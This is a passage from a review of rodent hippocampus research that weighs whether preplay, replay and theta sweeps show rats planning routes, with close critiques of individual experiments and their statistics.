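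*Intrinsic dynamics of randomly clustered networks generate place fields and preplay* (2024) shows that preplay can arise in a simple simulated circuit. The circuit's connections are random, except that cells belong to overlapping clusters and connect more densely within them. It has no stored map, and its only information about a track comes from simple landmark signals. At rest, activity passes from one cluster to the next. When the circuit receives the signals for a track, the same connections influence where each cell's place field falls, so the order of the fields resembles the order of firing at rest. Preplay was strongest when the clusters were distinct but overlapped enough for activity to spread between them. The same analysis of recordings from rats found preplay that was small but significant compared with shuffled time bins. Since a circuit like this produces preplay but cannot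 consider a route, preplay alone is not evidence that an animal is considering one.

### An arm the rats could see but not enter

Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues (2015), in *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, tested whether sequences can depend on what an animal has seen of a place it has never visited. They recorded 212 place cells in four rats on a T-shaped track. The rats first rested for at least an hour, before they had seen any of the track. They then ran 20 laps on the stem of the T, where they could see the two arms through a barrier of wooden bars but could not enter them. Next, the experimenter put rice at the end of one arm and stood beside it for at least ten minutes to hold the rats' interest. After another rest of at least an hour, the barrier was removed and the rats ran on both arms, which let the researchers determine the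 order of the cells' place fields.

The table gives the share of bursts in each rest that matched each part of the track, with the share of shuffled bursts that did so in brackets.

| Part of the track | Rest before seeing the track | Rest after seeing the food |
|---|---|---|
| Arm with food | 4.74% (4.56%) | 7.37% (4.86%) |
| Arm without food | 4.31% (3.80%) | 4.41% (4.22%) |
| Stem | 4.12% (4.08%) | Not reported |

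Sequences matched only the arm with food more often than chance, and only in the second rest. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues also call this preplay, but unlike the animals in Dragoi and Tonegawa's study, these rats knew the arm was there and held food. The sequences could therefore draw on knowledge of the arm, as a plan would have to.

The effect is small. Of 1,628 bursts in the second rest, 120 matched the arm with food, compared with about 79 expected by chance, based on shuffled data. The excess is about 41 events across four rats and more than four hours of rest, and there is no way to tell which events they are. Cells that would later fire on the arm with food were also more active than those for the other arm, by 78% in the first half of the baiting period and by 30% early in the second rest. The sequences still favoured the arm with food when the researchers equalised activity between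 the arms.

*eLife* published the reviewers' letters, which contain some of the best criticism of the experiment. The editors rejected the first version, whose title claimed that the hippocampus "constructs desired paths", and reconsidered it after an appeal. The reviewers objected that forward and reverse sequences were about equally common (6.9% and 7.8% of bursts). If the activity represented the way to the food, forward sequences should be more common. In response, Ólafsdóttir and colleagues withdrew the direct link to planning and changed the title. In the published discussion, they suggest that forward sequences might simulate the path and reverse ones evaluate it. That is possible, and a planner can also search backwards from a goal, but a circuit that can run its sequences in either direction would produce roughly equal numbers without planning.

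The reviewers also pointed out that the first rest contained no preplay of the stem, which contradicted Dragoi and Tonegawa. The authors answered that such preplay is subtle, that the complexity of their track might have weakened it, and that one analysis of the stem had only just missed significance (p = 0.053). The first two points are not very convincing. A reviewer noted that the effect in the earlier mouse study had looked stronger than the new one, so a method that could detect the new effect should have detected the earlier one easily. And the rats had not yet seen the track during the first rest, so its complexity could only have mattered later, by affecting where the cells' fields fell.

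It was still unclear whether the result was robust. Two rats had shown significant matches in the first rest, one for each arm, which could have been preplay or false positives. The reviewers insisted that the team also decode position using every spike, rather than only the first spike from each cell. In the three rats with enough cells for this analysis, 7.6% of bursts in the second rest matched the arm with food and 4.8% matched the other arm, where 5% would be expected by chance. The matches in the first rest were no longer significant, which makes it more likely that they were false positives.

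These findings don't connect the sequences to a decision. All four rats turned first towards the arm that had held the food, so there were no rats that chose differently for comparison, and on later laps the experimenters made them alternate between arms. The paper leaves open whether the rats were actively simulating the arm or whether the arm's importance simply made it more likely to be matched to an existing sequence.

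### Comparing with activity from before the experience

The first rest provides a baseline, which makes this experiment much more informative than a match between a sequence and a later path alone. If the arm with food had happened to resemble an order that the rats' cells often repeated, as in the invented example, that order should have been common in the first rest too. But matches to the arm with food rose by 2.6 percentage points between the rests, while matches to the other arm rose by 0.1. A fixed stock of sequences cannot easily explain this 2.5-point difference.

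The same comparison can test any claim that a sequence reflects knowledge of a path. The experimenter records the same cells before the animal has had any relevant experience, detects bursts in the same way, and measures how well they match the path the animal later takes. The recording has to come before the first lap, because learning can be very fast: Pfeiffer (2018), in *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, recounts that reverse replay can follow a single run along a new track. If seeing the place could matter, the recording has to come before that as well. (For an artificial network, the corresponding baseline is the same network before training.)

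An earlier rest might match the fields less well just because it is further from the later run in which they were measured, since the cells may change in between. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues checked for this with the stem, which the rats ran soon after the first rest, and still found no significant match. A second path that the animal has seen equally well, but has no reason to take, controls for changes that affect the whole recording. When the animal already knows the maze, the relevant experience is whatever has just changed, such as the place where it last found food, so the baseline has to come from before that change.

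## Comparing replay with the animal's next choice

A sequence that passes a shuffle test and exceeds a baseline from before the experience probably reflects something the rat has learned, but the rat may not be using that knowledge at the time. The third of the six questions is whether the path in a replay is related to the path the rat takes next. Laboratories that record from the same part of the hippocampus with similar equipment have reached opposite conclusions.

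### Replay of the way home

The best-known evidence for a link comes from the arena with 36 wells. Pfeiffer and Foster alternated two kinds of trial. In one, the rat had to search for chocolate in an unpredictable well. In the other, the chocolate was always in a well called Home, which the experimenters changed each day. The rats reached Home sooner and by shorter paths than they reached the unpredictable wells, so they evidently remembered where it was. During the first 19 trials of each day, the experimenters never used the same unpredictable well twice, so each of those journeys to Home had a new combination of start and goal.

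When a rat was away from Home, its replays ended at Home more often than at any other well. When Home moved on the second day, the most common end point moved too. Time spent at Home did not explain this, because wells where the rats had spent even longer showed no such effect. When a rat was at Home, its replays rarely represented the unpredictable well it had just come from, which was never the right place to go next.

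To compare a replay with the rat's actual path, Pfeiffer and Foster drew circles of increasing size around the rat. They then measured the angle, from the centre, between the points where the two paths crossed each circle. Identical directions give 0°, and unrelated ones average 90°. For replays that occurred away from Home, the angles to the path the rat took next clustered around zero, while the angles to the path it had just taken were spread more widely. This difference was also present when only the first 19 trials were analysed. The rats did not tend to face Home or their next path during these replays, so the sequences were not just representing whatever lay in front of them.

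A habit of replaying Home could still explain all of this, since a rat that has just drunk chocolate elsewhere often goes Home next. Journeys to other places are a better test. Before those journeys, replay still followed the rat's next path more closely than its last one. It also represented Home less than it did before journeys to Home, a difference that a fixed attraction to Home cannot produce.

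These figures are averages over hundreds of replays, so they don't show how reliably a single replay predicts the rat's next destination. Replays during the same stop also share the same next path, so they aren't independent evidence. The paper's p-values, one of which is below 10⁻³⁰, assume that they are.

### Replay that goes round barriers

In an open arena, a rat can run Home in a straight line. Widloski and Foster made the problem harder by placing barriers in six of 12 slots, chosen at random before each session, which allows 924 layouts. They also moved Home before each session. The rats could see and smell through the barriers but not walk through them. Some rats went through more than 90 sessions, so every blocked slot had been open many times before.

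The researchers divided each replay into short arrows showing how the decoded position moved from one moment to the next. Arrows scored high if they ran alongside a nearby barrier and low if they pointed straight at it. The researchers then scored the same replays against each of the other 923 layouts. In 27 of the 31 sessions with barriers, the real layout scored higher than 95% of the alternatives, compared with the one or two sessions expected by chance.

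Widloski and Foster also made a second measurement using all the candidate events, which contained about ten times as many spikes as the replays. For each pair of places, they measured the typical delay between activity representing the first place and activity representing the second. The delay was longer when a barrier stood between the two places.

The order in which the cells fired at rest changed to suit the new layout, but their place fields changed much less. Between neighbouring sessions, 58% of single-cell comparisons were stable, as were 87% of comparisons of the whole population's firing at one spot. Replays also looked largely the same when decoded with the place fields from a neighbouring session, so it is unlikely that a distorted map made straight sequences look like detours.

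This partly answers the fourth question, whether the activity follows changes in the map. A detour test, however, depends on the animal's first choice after it has met the barrier. Replay adapted quickly within each session, but the rats were running round the barriers as it adapted. Widloski and Foster also simulated a network whose connections mixed the old layout with the new one. Most of its replays went round the barrier and a few went through it, much as in the rats. If changed connections are enough to steer a sequence round a barrier, replay that goes round barriers need not come from a search for a route.

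A rat was also more likely to visit Home after a replay that ended there. This is closer to a trial-by-trial test than a comparison of average angles, but learning within a session could produce the same result. In the first half of a hypothetical session, replays of Home precede 20% of trials and the rat goes to Home on 30%. In the second half, when it knows the task better, the figures are 60% and 90%. Replay and choice are unrelated within each half, yet over the whole session the rat goes to Home on 75% of trials with a replay of Home and only 50% of trials without one. Comparing trials from the same stage of learning would remove this problem.

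*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* reanalysed recordings from rats in this kind of changing maze. Trials with an unpredictable well served as a control, because the rat had no known destination to plan for. If a rat steps through its route before leaving, a longer route should take longer to plan. The time that rats spent at the last well was unrelated to their distance from the goal, although people doing a similar task did show a relation. This is weak evidence against planning, because a replay lasts about a tenth of a second and any extra planning time could easily go unnoticed in the seconds a rat spends drinking.

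### Ripples before correct choices

Singer, Carr and colleagues (2013), in *Hippocampal SWR Activity Predicts Correct Decisions during the Initial Learning*, used a simpler measure than a decoded path. Their rats learned to visit the arms of a W-shaped track in the order centre, left, centre, right. A rat leaving the centre arm had to remember which outer arm it had visited last and go to the other. The researchers counted how many pairs of place cells fired together during ripples while the rat paused at the end of the centre arm.

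As the rats were learning, more pairs fired together before correct choices than before errors. This difference was absent when the rats were still performing poorly, and was not reliable once they had performed well for several sessions. In the learning period, the share of active pairs predicted whether the next choice would be right or wrong 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. The rat's previous choice from the centre arm, and whether it had been correct, gave 56%, so ripples carried only a little extra information.

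Most of the difference came from a lack of paired activity before errors. Of 778 pairs, 605 never fired together before an error, while only 27 never did so before a correct choice. By then there were fewer errors than correct choices, so pairs had fewer chances to fire together before an error. The statistical test partly accounted for this, but the raw counts exaggerate the contrast.

The activity before correct choices represented both the correct arm and the incorrect one, so it predicted whether the rat would choose correctly but not which way it would turn. Comparing the two options might well produce this pattern, but so might greater attention on some trials, which could improve both the rat's memory and the coordination of its cells.

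### An eight-arm maze with a moving goal

In the arena, the rat's next destination was usually also the place where it had most often found food. Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, designed a task to separate the two. Eight arms led out of a central box. To start a trial, the rat collected a drop of food at a home port and then held its nose in one of two central ports for 2 to 20 seconds. It could then enter any arm, but only one had food at the end. Once the rat found that arm, it could return for 4 to 15 rewards before the experimenters moved the food to another arm without warning.

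Four well-trained rats had plenty of time to plan while they paused in the box. Gillespie and colleagues decoded the ripples from these pauses and kept those that represented an arm. They first looked at trials in which the rat was searching for the new goal. In these trials, the arm it had just visited, the arm it would visit next and the previous goal were also all different. Chance was 12.5% of replays for each arm. The previous goal accounted for about 20%, although the rat was not about to go there. The next arm was replayed slightly more often than chance in two rats but not in the other two. The arm just visited was replayed much less often than chance.

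The results were much the same once the rats had found the current goal and were returning to it reliably. They still replayed the previous goal arm most. This period could be a better time to look for a plan, since a searching rat may have no particular destination in mind.

The conclusion in the paper's title is a little stronger than these averages support. A statistical model of all the search trials found a small increase in replay of the arm the rat chose next, in three of the four rats. The effect of the previous goal was much larger, with the rate of replay roughly doubling for an arm that had been the previous goal.

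The evidence from single trials counts more strongly against the planning account. If replaying the goal helps a rat reach it, the rat should make more errors when it hasn't replayed the goal. In three rats, replay of the current goal was about as common before errors as before correct choices, and in the fourth it was more common before errors. Gillespie and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish correct trials from errors by how many times the rat had replayed each relevant arm, but it did no better than chance, or barely better.

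Gillespie and colleagues made a similar comparison for the arm the rat visited next. Two rats replayed this arm more before errors than before correct choices, which they describe as the opposite of what planning predicts. That inference is weaker, because a rat planning a trip to the wrong arm might be expected to replay that arm before the error. However, replays of all the distant arms were more common before errors, so the increase probably had little to do with any one destination.

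The rats were no more or less likely to visit the previous goal after replaying it, so replay had no detectable effect as a reminder not to go back there. They stopped favouring the old arm within a few trials of the food moving, but kept replaying it more than other arms while they found and used at least two further goals.

The researchers also checked whether including many irrelevant replays had hidden the effect of a few informative ones. The result was the same when they analysed only the replays that ran outwards from the box, and when they analysed only the last replay before each choice. Other brain areas might still select the replays that matter and ignore the rest, but Gillespie and colleagues know of no evidence that they do.

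### Replay of places the animal avoids

Other experiments have found replay that favours the option the rat does not take. Carey and colleagues (2019) changed the value of the rewards in a two-option task, and replay favoured the path to the less preferred one. The experiment is related to the devaluation test, except that replay moved in the opposite direction from the rat's preference. According to Gillespie and colleagues, the Carey study found no relation between replay and choice from one trial to the next. Opposite habits can therefore make replay and choice disagree on average across a session even when they are unrelated on individual trials, just as similar habits can make them agree by chance.

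The experiment by Wu and colleagues (2017) is harder to place on either side. It used a track with a shock zone and no goal, and replay favoured the shock zone. Gillespie and colleagues describe these replays as preceding avoidance of the place they represented, and Pfeiffer counts the experiment among those in which replay predicts what an animal will do. A rat that was planning would have good reason to imagine walking into the shock zone and then decide against it. But the rats could also have replayed the zone because it was memorable, or because they had learned to avoid it, since results from the eight-arm maze suggest that rats replay places they have not visited lately. The most useful analysis would compare approaches with and without such a replay, to see whether rats were more likely to enter the shock zone when they had not replayed it.

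Ormond, Serka and Johansen (2023), in *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, let four rats choose among three arms that led back to food. In two of the arms, the rats received a shock to the eyelids. All four learned to take the safe arm. The 98 replays recorded after the shocks began showed no significant preference for the arm the rat chose next, the arm it had chosen last, the safe arm or the shock arms.

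With so few events, the test could have detected only a strong preference. Even if it had included all 98 events, the next arm would have had to account for about 47% of them, compared with 33% by chance, for the test to have an 80% chance of a significant result. The actual test used fewer events because it excluded trials on which the experimenters had closed two of the arms.

Most of the replays took place while doors held the rat at the main feeding site for ten seconds between trials. The few that occurred just before the rat entered an arm are more suggestive of planning. One rat had two of these, both running up a shock arm, and then took the safe arm. Another rat twice replayed a shock arm followed by the safe arm. Only one arm was open on each of those trials, so the rat had no choice to make, even though the sequence resembles weighing up two options.

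Ormond and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out planning. Earlier studies had reported replay of both paths to take and paths to avoid, so the team could not predict which arm a planning rat should replay, and almost any preference would have fitted some version of the theory. *Awake replay* (2025), a review of the rodent evidence, finds "only marginal evidence" that replay during waking supports decisions as the animal makes them.

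### Differences between the tasks

The experiments differed in what the rats had to do, how well they knew the task and how the researchers compared replay with choice.

| Study | Choice | Training | Main comparison with behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfeiffer and Foster | Open arena, 36 wells | Trained, new Home each day | Direction of replay against next and last path |
| Widloski and Foster | Nine wells among barriers | Trained, new Home and layout each session | The same, plus visits to Home after replay of Home |
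| Singer and colleagues | Two outer arms | Still learning | Paired firing before correct choices and errors |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Eight arms | Trained, goal moved within a session | Replayed arms against chosen arm, trial by trial |
| Ormond and colleagues | Three arms | Trained, but learning about the shocks | Share of replays that represented the next arm |

Gillespie and colleagues think that reward history explains much of the disagreement. In their maze, all four rats replayed the current goal more than usual only after it had rewarded them at least five times. In the arena, the rats drank at Home on every second trial, so they would have passed five rewards there early in the day. This can explain why so many replays ended at Home. Reward history does not as easily explain why the rats replayed Home less before journeys to other wells, because Home's reward history was the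 same wherever the rat was about to go. That reduction is therefore some of the best evidence for planning, and it would be worth repeating the comparison separately for each rat and trial.

A rat can do well in the eight-arm maze by returning to the last arm that held a reward and trying others when the rewards there stop. It needs to remember only one arm, and each arm is a single turn from the box, so the rat has little to work out from a model of the maze. The result is strong evidence that replay does not steer simple choices in well-trained rats, but weaker evidence about whether it steers rats that have to find a new way around barriers. Widloski and Foster gave their rats that problem, but they concentrated more on the shape of the replays than on whether individual replays predicted individual routes.

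Training may also matter. The link that Singer and colleagues found was strongest while the rats were learning, whereas Gillespie and colleagues deliberately studied rats that already knew the rules. Both results could be right if rats plan mainly while a task is new. But Igata and colleagues (2021) found that replay could represent an efficient route well before rats began to use it reliably, and that replay did not predict the path on the next trial. Replay during learning can thus be useful later without guiding the next choice.

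The studies' different criteria for selecting events could also contribute. Pfeiffer and Foster kept only extended paths, while Gillespie and colleagues also counted activity that stayed at one place in a distant arm. A brief memory of a place may well be less related to the animal's next journey than a replayed path to that place. However, the check with outward replays makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

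### The path just run

Several of these studies compare a rat's replays with the path it is about to take and the path it has just taken, and treat a closer match to the next path as a sign of planning. That comparison needs care because Mallory, Widloski and Foster (2025), in *The time course and organization of hippocampal replay*, found that for the first three seconds after a rat stopped, its replays avoided the path it had just run. Replays in close succession also avoided repeating one another. In a simulated network, both effects appeared when neurons became less responsive after firing, which would tend to steer a new sequence away from the recent path.

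Replay can match a rat's next path more often than its last one without containing any information about the rat's intentions. This would happen at a junction if the rat never turned back, and its replays never showed the arm it came from but were otherwise random. Replay would then never match the last arm, and it would match the next arm more often when there were fewer options: one time in seven with eight arms, half the time with three, and every time on a simple track with only two directions.

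The fair comparison is between the arm the rat takes and the other arms it could have taken. Gillespie and colleagues in effect did this by comparing each arm with chance and with the remaining arms. Their rats also avoided replaying the last arm they had visited. Tiredness lasting three seconds cannot fully explain this, because the rats also replayed arms visited one or two trials before less often than arms they had not visited for more than five trials, and those visits were much more than three seconds apart.

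The same illusion can arise in an open arena. Suppose that neither replay nor the rat's next path ever falls within 45° of the direction the rat came from, and that the two are otherwise random and unrelated. Replay will then differ from the next path by about 83° on average, and from the last path by about 113°. So even a large difference between these averages is not enough to show that replay is related to the next path.

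Avoidance of the last path would produce only a slight excess of small angles between replays and the next path, whereas Pfeiffer and Foster found a strong concentration around zero. It also wouldn't make replays end at Home. They also found that replays away from Home matched the next path better than replays at Home did. Cell fatigue should affect replay in both places, so it is harder to explain that difference this way, unless the replays tended to come at different times after the rat had stopped.

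When rats were at Home, their replays pointed away from the path they had taken there. Pfeiffer and Foster suggested that this might reflect the rules of the task, since returning to the last unpredictable well was never correct. There is now a simpler explanation, because fatigue in the cells that had just fired along that path would produce the same pattern.

Mallory and colleagues also found that replay of past experience dominated later in a stop. The rats in the eight-arm maze often had to wait many seconds before choosing, so a larger share of their replays may have come from this later period. Nobody seems to have tested whether this explains the different results, but an easy test would be to compare only replays from the same time after stopping.

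### What a correlation would prove

Let a be the rat's next choice, r the content of its replays, and h everything the experimenter knows about the trial: where the rat starts, its recent choices and rewards, how far it has learned the task, and how long it has been standing still. Replay carries extra information about the choice if

P(a | r, h) ≠ P(a | h)

Knowing what the rat replayed should change the prediction for a trial even when the trial's history, h, is already known. The experimenter should fit the prediction on some trials and test it on others. A replayed path can become either more or less likely to be chosen, as long as the relation is consistent enough to predict choices on the new trials. Singer and colleagues' comparison of ripples with the previous trial comes closest to this standard, although they predicted whether the rat would choose correctly and had only part of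 h.

A positive correlation could mean that replay helps the rat choose a path. It could also mean that the rat has already chosen and replay reflects the decision. Or a memory of the goal might influence both the replay of the way to Home and the walk there, without either depending on the other.

A negative correlation could mean that the rat has considered a path and rejected it. It would also appear if the hippocampus tended to refresh memories of places that the rat was not visiting. If the rat is rejecting options, it should enter the avoided place more often on trials when the replay doesn't occur, whereas if the replay only refreshes memories, its absence should make no immediate difference.

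A rat may be planning even if its replays don't correlate with its next choice. It might replay every available path before each choice and then take the best one. Its replays would then be the same whatever it chose, so they wouldn't predict the choice, even though the choice depended on them. Activity elsewhere in the brain might still distinguish the chosen path from the others. Gillespie and colleagues describe work by Shin and colleagues (2019) in which rats replayed more than one possible path, but activity in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex was better coordinated during replay of the path the rat went on to take.

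That defence does not fit the eight-arm maze results well. On average, the rats replayed the arm they were about to choose less than once per trial, and on many trials they did not replay it at all. If a rat compared all its options by replaying them, it could not keep choosing arms it had not replayed. Either the recordings missed many of the relevant replays, or the rats were choosing in some other way.

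Even if a replay passes the test above, the rat's memory of where it wants to go could be affecting both the replay and the choice. The list h contains only what the experimenter can observe, so it leaves out this memory. Two trials with identical histories may still differ in how well the rat remembers the goal at that moment.

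## Looking ahead while moving

A rat may not set off until many seconds after a replay, whereas theta sweeps continue up to the junction where it has to choose which way to turn. If the hippocampus contributes to a decision while the rat is making it, it is more likely to do so through sweeps than through replay.

### How a sweep arises

When a rat enters a place cell's field, the cell fires late in the theta cycle, then earlier in each successive cycle as the rat crosses the field. Neuroscientists call this shift phase precession, and a cell will show it if its rhythm is slightly faster than theta. Suppose theta runs at 8 cycles a second and the cell fires 9 bursts a second. A theta cycle then lasts 125 milliseconds but the bursts are 111 milliseconds apart, so each burst comes 14 milliseconds earlier in its cycle than the one before.

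Suppose the rat runs at 30 cm a second through the overlapping fields of cells A, B and C, each 30 cm long and starting 10 cm after the previous one. When the rat is 25 cm into A's field, it is 15 cm into B's and 5 cm into C's. A therefore fires early in the cycle, B about 42 milliseconds later and C about 42 milliseconds after B. The decoded position moves from 10 cm behind the rat to 10 cm ahead of it in 83 milliseconds, eight times the rat's running speed. The next cycle starts near the rat again.

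A rat that hesitates for two seconds at a junction has time for about 16 sweeps, enough to represent each of two arms several times before it turns. But hippocampal sweeps averaged only 27 cm in one large set of recordings from open arenas, whereas the replays in the arena with 36 wells covered up to two metres. A sweep could help a rat decide which way to turn next, but it would seldom cover a whole route.

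The rat in the example has no decision to make, but its cells still fire in forward sweeps. These sweeps may serve memory rather than planning, because they make cells with neighbouring fields fire close enough together to strengthen the connections between them. Sweeps support a claim of planning only if they show something that running forwards would not produce by itself, such as representing an arm the rat is not facing or changing with the rat's destination.

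### Sweeps at a junction

Rats sometimes stop at a junction and look one way and then the other before choosing. Psychologists call this vicarious trial and error, because the rat seems to try out the options without walking down them. Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, recorded from CA3, a subregion of the hippocampus, as rats made such choices in mazes built from T-junctions. The position decoded from the neural activity swept down one arm and then the other. It ran ahead of the rat more often than behind it, and similar sweeps occurred as rats recovered from an error. The recordings contained a strong theta rhythm and no ripples, so the sweeps were not replays.

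If hippocampal sweeps tend to go where the head is pointing, a rat that looks left and then right will produce a sweep down each arm of a maze even if it isn't comparing them, though it will look very much like it is considering its options. To rule out this explanation, an experimenter needs a task in which the rat often faces away from the places it might want to go.

In *Hippocampal theta sequences reflect current goals*, Wikenheiser and Redish (2015) found that sweeps reached farther ahead when rats were travelling to a distant goal than to a near one, and that the reach of the sweeps predicted where the rat would stop. On arrival, the sweeps were similar wherever the journey had begun, which suggests that the longer reach was not a general effect of being on a long journey. Sweeps also lengthen when a rat runs faster, so these comparisons have to allow for speed. Even after allowing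 for speed, the sweeps may only reflect a choice already made, because a rat on its way has probably chosen its destination.

The link between sweeps and goals does not appear in every task. *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples* (2022) reports that activity during ripples quickly came to represent a newly learned goal, but theta sequences did not become oriented towards it.

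Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found a more regular pattern. As rats approached a fork, hippocampal activity represented one upcoming path in one theta cycle and the other in the next, covering both in a quarter of a second. Individual cells often fired on every second cycle. This skipping was strongest just before the choice point, as one would expect if it helped the rats choose. But the alternation also occurred while rats ran without pausing to look around, and cells that represented opposite directions of travel alternated in the same way.

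The sweeps did not predict which arm the rat would take. As with replay, this does not rule out that the rat compares both arms before every choice. But a circuit that switches sides on every cycle, even when the rat has nothing to decide, would produce the same result.

### Alternation with nothing to choose

In *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025) found such switching in 16 rats searching an open arena for scattered crumbs, with no junction and no fixed goal. They recorded an average of 769 cells at once from the entorhinal cortex, a major source of input to the hippocampus, and the neighbouring parasubiculum. Sweeps ran forwards at about 24° to one side of the head and then the other. In 80% of sets of three successive sweeps, the middle sweep went to the opposite side from the other two, compared with 61%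 in shuffled data.

Place cells in the hippocampus showed the same pattern. In the six rats with recordings from both areas, hippocampal sweeps went to the same side as entorhinal sweeps in 70% of cycles and came about 19 milliseconds later. The hippocampus may therefore receive the alternation from its entorhinal input.

The sweeps also went to places the rat could not have chosen to go. On raised tracks, they ran off the edge into space the rat had never visited, and in the arena they passed through opaque walls. They continued in darkness and during REM sleep. Vollan and colleagues suggest that the sweeps sample the surrounding space so that the brain can build or retrieve a map of it. To test this idea, they simulated an agent that had no goal and never chose a path. It pointed each sweep where it would overlap least with the area its recent sweeps had covered. On a straight path, the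 agent settled into alternating between about 33° left and 33° right. When the researchers gave it a rat's actual sweeps up to a given moment, its choice for the next sweep alternated in step with the rat's in 69% of cycles, compared with 50% by chance.

*Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* (Nakano, Barry and Clopath, 2026) explains how this sampling could look like deliberation. In a T-maze, the decoder's map usually covers only the track. If a sweep runs 20° to the left of the stem and out over empty space, the closest match on the track may be the left arm. The decoded sweep will then appear to go up the stem and turn left. When Nakano and colleagues simulated straight sweeps that did not depend on the shape of the maze, standard decoding made them appear to alternate between the two arms.

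They then analysed recordings that Vollan's team had made from a rat in an M-shaped maze. Sweeps alternated at the junction, where the rat had to remember which arm came next. The sweeps also alternated on the way back, when the correct turn was always into the centre arm, and at corners with only one way to go. At the junction, the entorhinal cells fired around 35 milliseconds before the matching place cells.

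Nakano and colleagues also tested whether the sweeps ran straight or bent with the track. As a rat nears the junction, straight sweeps of a fixed length should start to overshoot the arms, so cells with fields in the arms should fire most a little before the junction. If the sweeps follow the track, these cells should fire most at the junction itself. The recorded peak came before the junction, which weakly favours straight sweeps. The analysis used 21 cells, the result was only just significant, and choosing the highest point before testing it makes a difference easier to find.

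All the maze recordings came from one rat. Even if the sweeps alternated at every corner, other brain areas could still use them for decisions at a junction and ignore them elsewhere. A fixed alternation also cannot easily explain some other results. Nakano and colleagues cite Comrie and colleagues (2024), who found that activity during theta changed with a task's rules and rewards and sometimes represented distant places. They also cite later work by Vollan's group in which sweeps could follow the direction of food.

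### The Honeycomb maze

*Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) analysed a task that separates the direction of the goal from the directions in which the rat faces and moves. The Honeycomb maze consists of 61 hexagonal platforms that can rise and sink separately. A rat waits on a raised platform for about ten seconds, often turning round on the spot. Two neighbouring platforms then rise, at least one of them closer to an unmarked goal, and the rat steps onto one. This repeats until the rat reaches the goal, usually by an indirect path.

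The researchers used recordings from five well-trained rats, with about 105 place cells in each. They decoded position in windows one-sixth of a theta cycle long and kept the longest outward movement in each cycle, provided that it lasted at least half the cycle. This gave 137,651 sweeps. To measure how closely the sweeps followed the goal, they calculated

R = (1/N) √[(Σ cos θᵢ)² + (Σ sin θᵢ)²]

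θᵢ is the angle between sweep i and the direction of the goal, and N is the number of sweeps. R is 1 if every sweep makes the same angle with the goal and 0 if the angles are spread evenly around the circle. For two sweeps, one straight at the goal and one at 90° to it, R is about 0.71. The sweeps here centred on the goal, but R alone doesn't show this, because it would also be high if sweeps always missed the goal by the same angle.

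R was highest for the goal, lower for the direction of movement and lowest for the direction of the head. When a rat moved away from the goal, its sweeps ran backwards, through the rat's position and towards the goal. The timing of single cells matched this pattern, with cells firing progressively earlier in the cycle as a rat approached the goal and progressively later as it moved away. Neither ordinary phase precession, which would have kept the sweeps running forwards, nor a bias towards where the rat was looking can explain these results.

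The shape of the maze might account for some of the alignment. When a rat is on a platform near the edge, the decoder can only place a sweep further inside the maze, and the goal may lie in that direction too. The best control is a change of goal in the same maze. Four of the rats learned a new goal, and their sweeps then aligned with it more closely than with the old one. The fifth kept going to the old goal despite extended training, so Yu and colleagues left it out. Its sweeps would have been worth examining, because the rat was heading for a place where the food no longer was.

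### Sweeps before right and wrong choices

Yu and colleagues next compared 24,200 sweeps from the last five seconds before correct choices with 7,938 from before errors. A choice was correct if the rat took the platform nearer the goal. Sweeps followed the goal more closely before correct choices. Distance complicates the comparison because rats made more errors when they were far from the goal, where sweeps also followed the goal more closely. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for distance statistically (p = 0.031) and when they matched the two sets of trials for distance (p = 0.014).

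Both tests compared one pair of numbers for each of the five rats. They were one-sided, so they counted only a difference in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would double the p-values to about 0.06 and 0.03, and the first would miss the usual 0.05 threshold. A further analysis of individual sweeps agreed with these results. It allowed for differences between rats, but sweeps before the same choice, like replays during the same stop, are not independent of each other, and a five-second wait can contain 40 sweeps.

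The rats also did not yet know which platforms would rise, so the sweeps during the wait could not have been comparing the two options. A rat that knows the direction of the goal can wait and then step onto whichever platform lies closer to that direction. This requires remembering where the goal is, but not working out a series of steps. By the definition used here, a signal for the goal's direction is not yet a plan, though a planner could use it.

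Sweep direction was unrelated to the direction the rat faced or moved, either before or afterwards. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the sweeps were not just copies of an intended movement. But Vollan and colleagues argue that if sweeps were involved in planning, their direction should correlate with the rat's subsequent movement. That is a hard test to pass in the Honeycomb maze, because the platform in the direction of the goal often does not rise. A fairer test would be whether a sweep predicts which of the two available platforms the rat chooses, after controlling for the goal's position.

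Nobody disrupted the sweeps in this experiment, so a better memory of the goal on some trials could account for both the sweeps and the correct choices.

Yu and colleagues analysed 85,210 sweeps from Pfeiffer and Foster's recordings in the arena with 36 wells. Sweeps aligned with the goal about twice as strongly when rats were heading Home as when they were searching for an unpredictable well, so the alignment depends on the task.

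They also found 537 candidate replay events in the Honeycomb maze, from times when the rats were still and at least 50 cm from the goal. These too tended to run towards the goal, whichever way the rat was facing. The rats could not walk straight there, so the events can't simply be repeats of paths they had taken. Yu and colleagues suggest that sweeps strengthen connections between cells with neighbouring fields, and that replay later joins several sweeps into a longer path. If so, replay towards a goal would result from earlier sweeps, and the rat need not be choosing a route when it occurs. They analysed the direction of the events but did not test whether the events predicted the rat's next choice.

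### Sampling, pointing and evaluating

The findings in the open arena and the Honeycomb maze need not conflict, since the first task had no fixed goal and the second did. *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation* (2025) shows how one circuit can produce the alternation. Cells in the model fatigue after firing, so activity that went left in one cycle tends to go right in the next. The same kind of fatigue may also steer replay away from the path just run. Yu and colleagues added a goal-direction input to a model of this kind. Simulated sweeps pointed at the goal when the input was on and alternated around the direction of movement when it was off.

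Neither pattern amounts to evaluating options. Comrie, Frank and Kay (2022) argue in *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* that the hippocampus produces many kinds of alternatives to present experience, and that planning is only one possible use for them. The table shows what the simplest version of each account predicts.

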